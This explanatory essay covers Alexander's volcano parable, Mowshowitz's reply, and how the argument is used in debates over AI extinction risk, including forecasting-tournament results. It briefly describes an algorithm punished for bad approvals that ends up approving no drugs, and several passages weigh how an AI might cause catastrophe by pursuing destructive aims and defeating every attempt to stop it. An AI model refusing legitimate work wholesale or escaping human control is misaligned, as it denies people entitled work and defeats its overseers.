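Mowshowitz thinks false confidence is mostly the listener's fault. Anyone who knows that a rule is right 99.9% of the time should expect the experts to know it too, and should hardly react when they repeat it. If an expert denies something without being asked, Mowshowitz would even consider it slightly more likely, because the expert felt a need to deny it. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when experts hide that they are only repeating the rule. Alexander's forecaster says his forecasts come from a statistical model, and a listener who believes him has no reason to discount them.

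Mowshowitz also points out that experts who only repeat a rule can still confirm that it applies. Suppose a patient knows that 99.9% of ordinary backaches are harmless, but is only 90% sure that hers is ordinary, and other backaches are harmless 90% of the time. She should be 98.9% confident that she is fine. If a doctor recognizes her backache as ordinary, that can rise to 99.9% without any tests. But the doctor has to look at her first, because an answer that every patient gets doesn't confirm that her backache is ordinary.

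Mowshowitz's larger complaint, as with the guard, is that Alexander misunderstands the job. The queen's advisers gave her what she rewarded, and Mowshowitz says the full text on the cult's rock is "Tell the queen the volcano is not erupting". He compares her to someone who punishes a machine-learning algorithm for approving bad drugs and then finds that it never approves any drugs.

On this account, the rule doesn't have to be accurate for experts to repeat it. An adviser who gets into trouble for every warning will say "no" whether the chance of an eruption is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 3. This incentive explains the answers of the island's advisers better than laziness does.

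### Planting false signs

Mowshowitz first suggests that the queen should let others judge whether a warning was justified, reward it if it was, and punish failures to notice. She should also keep track of how often alarms ought to happen, and become suspicious if they stop. Ten honest volcanologists who erred independently would have less than a 2% chance of going twenty years without an alarm, so she could detect a society of cultists long before an eruption. But cultists who knew about the test could pass it by occasionally raising an alarm at random.

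He also suggests having three departments check the volcano without talking to each other. If two warn her and the third doesn't, she punishes the third. With the same error rates, this would expose a rock-reading department only about once in 800 years, and two-thirds of those exposures would come with a real eruption.

His idea of dumping something strange-smelling beside the volcano to see who reports it would work much faster. A volcanologist who notices 90% of such smells would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times, while a cultist would miss them all.

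Many countries already require something similar at airports. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe how software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveler's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain. Earlier researchers found that detection improved at airports that adopted the system, but the performance data are classified.

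Planted targets can also make people better at finding real ones, though the benefit may be limited to the kind planted most often. In one experiment, Becker and colleagues had students look for a rare T or O, and added extra trials in which 80% of the targets were the same letter. The students then found 79% of the real targets with that letter, compared with 71% without the extra trials. The rise for the other letter, from 67% to 70%, could have been due to chance. If the queen planted only smells, her volcanologists might likewise get better at noticing smells but still miss other signs of an eruption, such as lava.

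The evidence for using a second searcher is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses, including having two people search together. Of these, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. More false alarms would also make the queen lose her honest volcanologists even faster, unless she had stopped dismissing people for false alarms.

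### Ukraine and the grant applications

In his March 2022 post on the invasion of Ukraine, Alexander graded pundits on their forecasts. The military strategist Edward Luttwak got a C. He had foreseen that Ukraine would be very hard to conquer, but had insisted that Russia would not invade and called American intelligence "always wrong". Michael Tracey, a journalist who had doubted the official warnings, got a D despite writing a thoughtful account of his mistake.

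Richard Hanania, another critic of American foreign policy, got a B-minus. He put the chance of an invasion at 65% on 2 February and at 95% just before it began, though he wrongly expected little Ukrainian resistance. Hanania wrote that there was plenty of evidence to examine, including satellite images of troop movements, but people kept telling him that some commentator had always been right. The queen in Alexander's parable likewise trusted her cultists because they had always been right.

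Ukraine is an imperfect example of the essay's argument. At the end of January, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an invasion a 44% chance. Distrusting the intelligence agencies may have worked well in the past, but by then the pundits were applying that rule to an event with nearly even odds, and the forecast was public.

Alexander doesn't entirely trust his own grades. He suspects that the successful forecasters were mostly biased, like the unsuccessful ones, but that their biases happened to match events. He found no pundit who had predicted both the invasion and the strong resistance. Someone who warned of war every year would also have looked wise that March. In the same way, one eruption isn't enough to tell an honest volcanologist from someone who always says the volcano is erupting.

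In the grants post, Alexander admits to using a few rocks himself. One is that no new social network will kill Facebook, and another is that nobody will ever use argument-mapping software. Although he warns against trying to beat such rules, he thinks philanthropy needs some people to fund the obvious choices and others to look for what the rules miss. He writes that anyone who expects to do the evaluation half-heartedly should give the money to an existing charity.

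## How the essay is used in arguments about AI risk

Alexander's essay never mentions artificial intelligence, and comes closest with "This potential threat won't destroy the world", the last in its list of things that are almost always true. He ends by defending the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, against people who mock them for thinking hard about "obvious" questions. Many rationalists have long worried that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. A common reply is that people have always predicted the end of the world and been wrong every time.

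The essay offers an answer to the argument that AI risk can be dismissed because past predictions of doom were wrong. Someone who dismisses every such prediction will have an excellent record without having examined any of them, so the record is weak evidence about a new one. It is even weaker evidence about extinction, because anyone alive to check the record will find that humanity has survived, however great the danger was.

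The essay doesn't show that the risk from AI is high. A listener who learns that reassuring experts were only repeating the rule that doomsday predictions are almost always wrong should be as reassured as that rule alone justifies. Any further worry requires evidence about AI itself. Otherwise the same reasoning would make every doomsday prophet more believable.

### Mowshowitz's exception

In his reply to the essay, Mowshowitz defends the weatherman who never warns of hurricanes, but says the calculation looks very different if the hurricane stands for an unsafe artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI with the full range of human abilities) or an engineered plague that kills everyone. A 2% chance of human extinction would justify most precautions, even though a 2% chance of losing a few ships might not justify keeping the fleet in port.

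Mowshowitz doesn't estimate how likely such an AI is, and he adds that people sometimes exaggerate rare dangers. The size of the disaster can't replace an estimate of its probability. If it could, anyone could justify any sacrifice by describing a large enough catastrophe, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

Other writers make similar arguments without relying on the essay. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls assuming that the field must have good reasons not to worry about extinction, then concluding after ten years in it that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing by 2012, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. This is one person's account, but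 it describes the false confidence that worried Alexander, because a newcomer mistook the field's habit for a considered judgment.

*Don't Worry*, a post by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article about nuclear chain reactions. French physicists had found that the reaction in their uranium died out because the neutrons moved too fast, and most scientists thought this was probably true of chain reactions in general. But engineers could slow the neutrons down or use material that fast neutrons would split. Sandberg sees the same mistake in claims that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous.

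The physicists based their judgment on an experiment, unlike the experts in the essay who could be replaced by a rock. They went wrong by extending the result to conditions they hadn't tested. Their mistake is also weak evidence about AI. Alexander has admitted elsewhere that a single example proves little, whether it is experts wrongly calling something impossible or a scare that came to nothing.

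### Eight reasons not to listen

People who dismiss AI risk by rule of thumb may be using good rules. In 2019 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, collected eight ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

- The people raising the alarm are outsiders, not experts.
- Predictions that a new technology will bring disaster have a poor record.
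- Nobody can explain concretely how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- No test could prove it false.
- It is too extreme.
- It doesn't fit researchers' experience of their own systems, which are "dumb as doorknobs".
- It is too far off to study usefully.

Krueger argues that nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, so people need quick ways to decide which ones deserve attention. He writes that believers in AI takeover can look like flat-earthers at first glance. He isn't sure that a researcher who has seen only a few headlines about Elon Musk has any duty to look further, but he thinks researchers should not refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect.

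He didn't endorse all eight heuristics. He wrote them as someone who had barely encountered the arguments might, and said that many of them rested on misunderstandings. A commenter who claimed to be a senior safety researcher complained that some were deliberate strawmen, and that a list of good heuristics should contain good ones.

The editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, took the list more seriously. Even after learning the arguments for AI risk, the editor found six of the eight items compelling and reported being distinctly more skeptical because of all six. The editor left out the two about outsiders and science fiction, which are factually wrong. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that an "intelligence explosion" might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and by 2019 the AI researcher Stuart Russell was among the experts who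 had voiced concern.

The six rules overlap, so they shouldn't count as six separate pieces of evidence. A prediction of human extinction is bound to be extreme, hard to test and unlike anything in a researcher's experience, so one unusual feature of the claim triggers several rules at once.

Another commenter pointed out that the rule about testing also combines two ideas. The first is that research goes better when people can quickly find out whether they were right. That is hard with a disaster that can happen only once, and the commenter had stayed out of the field for years for that reason. The second is to trust only claims that somebody has already verified, which fails whenever people have to act before they can see the result, as the islanders must with an eruption.

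Some of Krueger's rules respond to evidence, while others work like Alexander's rock. A researcher who relies on experience with current systems, or who asks for a concrete account of how the disaster would happen, may reach a different conclusion next year. But the rule that "extreme predictions are usually wrong" gives the same answer however the systems change. It is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but a poor reason to ignore later developments.

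### Warnings that come before the danger

The volcano story is about advisers who never give a warning. Alexander's later post, *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, is about people who warn repeatedly and lose their credibility, and it discusses AI explicitly. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) released a recording of the post on 5 December.

Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient survives those too. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. Alexander concludes that "this will happen eventually, and it might happen now" doesn't become a failed prediction just because it didn't happen this time.

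A calculation with invented numbers shows why the doctor was right to keep warning. Suppose the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg. The first dose, 100 mg, then has a 5% chance of killing the patient. If he survives each dose, the chance rises to 8% for 250 mg, 14% for 500 mg and 33% for 1,000 mg, partly because the steps get bigger. Surviving the earlier doses lowers the chance that 1,000 mg is lethal from 50% to 33%, but each dose is still more dangerous than the one before.

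Alexander's second example is the war in Ukraine. Some commentators argued that people who feared escalation were wrong, since Russia hadn't used nuclear weapons after earlier deliveries of Western arms. Alexander compares the theory that each new type of weapon brings a 2% chance of Vladimir Putin launching a tactical nuclear weapon with the theory that the chance is zero. If both theories start at 50%, three deliveries without a launch lower the probability of the first only to 48.5%.

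About 34 quiet deliveries would make the frightening theory half as likely as the calm one. If the frightening theory were true, the chance of a launch during those deliveries would be about 50%. A risk can therefore be serious in the long run even though each quiet episode is only slight evidence against it.

Alexander admits that he has made the mistake himself, by letting earlier false alarms persuade him that a question was settled. In 2024 he dismissed concerns about Joe Biden's mental decline because similar accusations in 2020 and 2022 had seemed wrong. But he puts the chance that a man of that age develops dementia at about 4% a year, so after two years without checking, there was about an 8% chance that Biden had developed it without Alexander noticing.

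Alexander discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. According to him, opponents said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ computing operations, then 10²⁴, and were now worrying about 10²⁵. He compares this to the patient mocking the doctor.

His figure for the bill is wrong. The bill's main threshold was 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. This threshold also better fits his description of the bill as covering models slightly larger than any that existed. The error doesn't affect his argument, which would work for any threshold that no model had yet crossed.

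### Does the danger have to grow?

Alexander thinks only some repeated warnings deserve this patience. He imagines Penny Panic, who announces before each election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. They win several times without becoming dictators. He argues that a drug becomes more dangerous as the dose rises, and an old man more likely to die as he ages, but the chance of dictatorship doesn't climb towards certainty with each election. He compares AI to the drug because it will eventually become powerful.

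The power of AI meets that condition more easily than the chance of extinction does. More powerful systems can do more harm, but the chance of extinction needn't rise with their power if defenses improve as quickly. A commenter on the post argued that many people with slightly weaker AIs could stop one person with a stronger one, especially after practicing on earlier threats. Another replied that the gap in ability might be too large, and that the weaker AIs might be unreliable or busy fighting each other. In comparing AI with the drug, Alexander assumes an answer to this dispute.

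His Putin example doesn't meet the condition either, at least as he calculates it, because the risk stays at 2% each time. A few quiet episodes can't refute a small risk, whether or not it grows. Alexander accepts that the same defense would work for Penny if she claimed only a 2% chance of dictatorship per term. If she claimed 90%, she should lose credibility fast. In his example, a listener who thinks a dictatorship almost impossible, but gives Penny an even chance of being right, first puts the chance of dictatorship at 45%, then lowers it to 0.09% after three safe elections.

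### When does a warning count as wrong?

Several commenters objected that this could be used to defend a false warning forever. One asked when someone who wrongly believes that an event is inevitable should give up that belief. Another replied with an example in which you are 99% sure that something will happen in the next 1,000 days, and think each day equally likely. If it hasn't happened after 990 days, your confidence should have dropped to about 50%.

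| Quiet days so far | Chance that it will still happen | Chance that it happens tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

For most of the period, days without a disaster barely weaken the belief that one is coming. The belief falls sharply near the end, but by then the chance of a disaster the next day is about 50 times what it was at the start. A person can therefore become much less sure that a disaster is coming and still have more reason to take precautions tomorrow.

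The example works because its warning has an end date. A warning about AI could set its limit as a date, an amount of computing power or an amount of training data, and it isn't obvious which to use. If someone says only that AI will eventually be catastrophic, nobody can tell when they are wrong. The objection is fair against that kind of warning, but it fails when someone states a probability and a period, because others can then work out how much each year without a catastrophe should count as evidence against the warning.

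### What forecasters said in 2022

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes a more specific case for ignoring the experts, arguing that specialists consistently overestimate dangers from their own field and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the broader argument that people who expect the world to change tremendously are usually wrong. But if nobody can forecast more than ten years ahead, confident predictions that AI will be safe are no better founded than confident predictions of disaster.

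From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute measured the disagreement in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks facing humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

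The superforecasters put the risk at 0.38%, so they were not simply following the rule that threats never destroy the world. With some 8 billion lives at stake, that amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Someone could accept the lower estimate and still think the danger deserved a great deal of attention.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of arguing, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so the disagreement didn't come mainly from different expectations about the near future.

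There are reasons to treat both estimates cautiously. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out before the end of the tournament. The wording of the question may matter too. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee guessed that this would affect the tournament's participants less.

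### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's questions, and it reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual results on four tests: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension of long texts (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

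| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they too thought each outcome would probably not happen. The four results are closely related, since a general improvement in language models would raise all of them, so they count as fewer than four independent failures.

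The same forecasters expected too much change in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. Alexander's futurist, whose rock says that nothing ever changes, would have been right to doubt press releases about hydrogen but not those about AI.

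He might have done rather well over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. This supports Alexander's claim that such a rule is hard to beat, which Mowshowitz had doubted. There was weak evidence that the forecasters' median forecasts beat the no-change formula, but they did not beat one that extended current trends. For AI, extending the trend is much less reassuring than predicting no change, because the trend was steep.

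Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The short-range results therefore didn't indicate whether the optimists or the pessimists were right about extinction. Most of the questions had little to do with how AI could cause a catastrophe, so accuracy on them might not have correlated with risk estimates even if one side was right.

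AI has kept improving since. In July 2025, when AI systems reached olympiad gold, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was about 5%. By 2026 the best models were scoring several times higher. Anyone who still applies the futurist's rule to AI is ignoring an obvious change, like the shaking ground on the queen's island.

A mathematics score doesn't measure the risk of extinction. For AI to kill everyone, a system would have to pursue a destructive aim, or people would have to use it for one, and every attempt to stop it would have to fail. Greater ability makes such a disaster easier to imagine and removes one reason to dismiss it, namely that the systems are too stupid. But it doesn't show what future systems will try to do or how well people will control them.

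The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.
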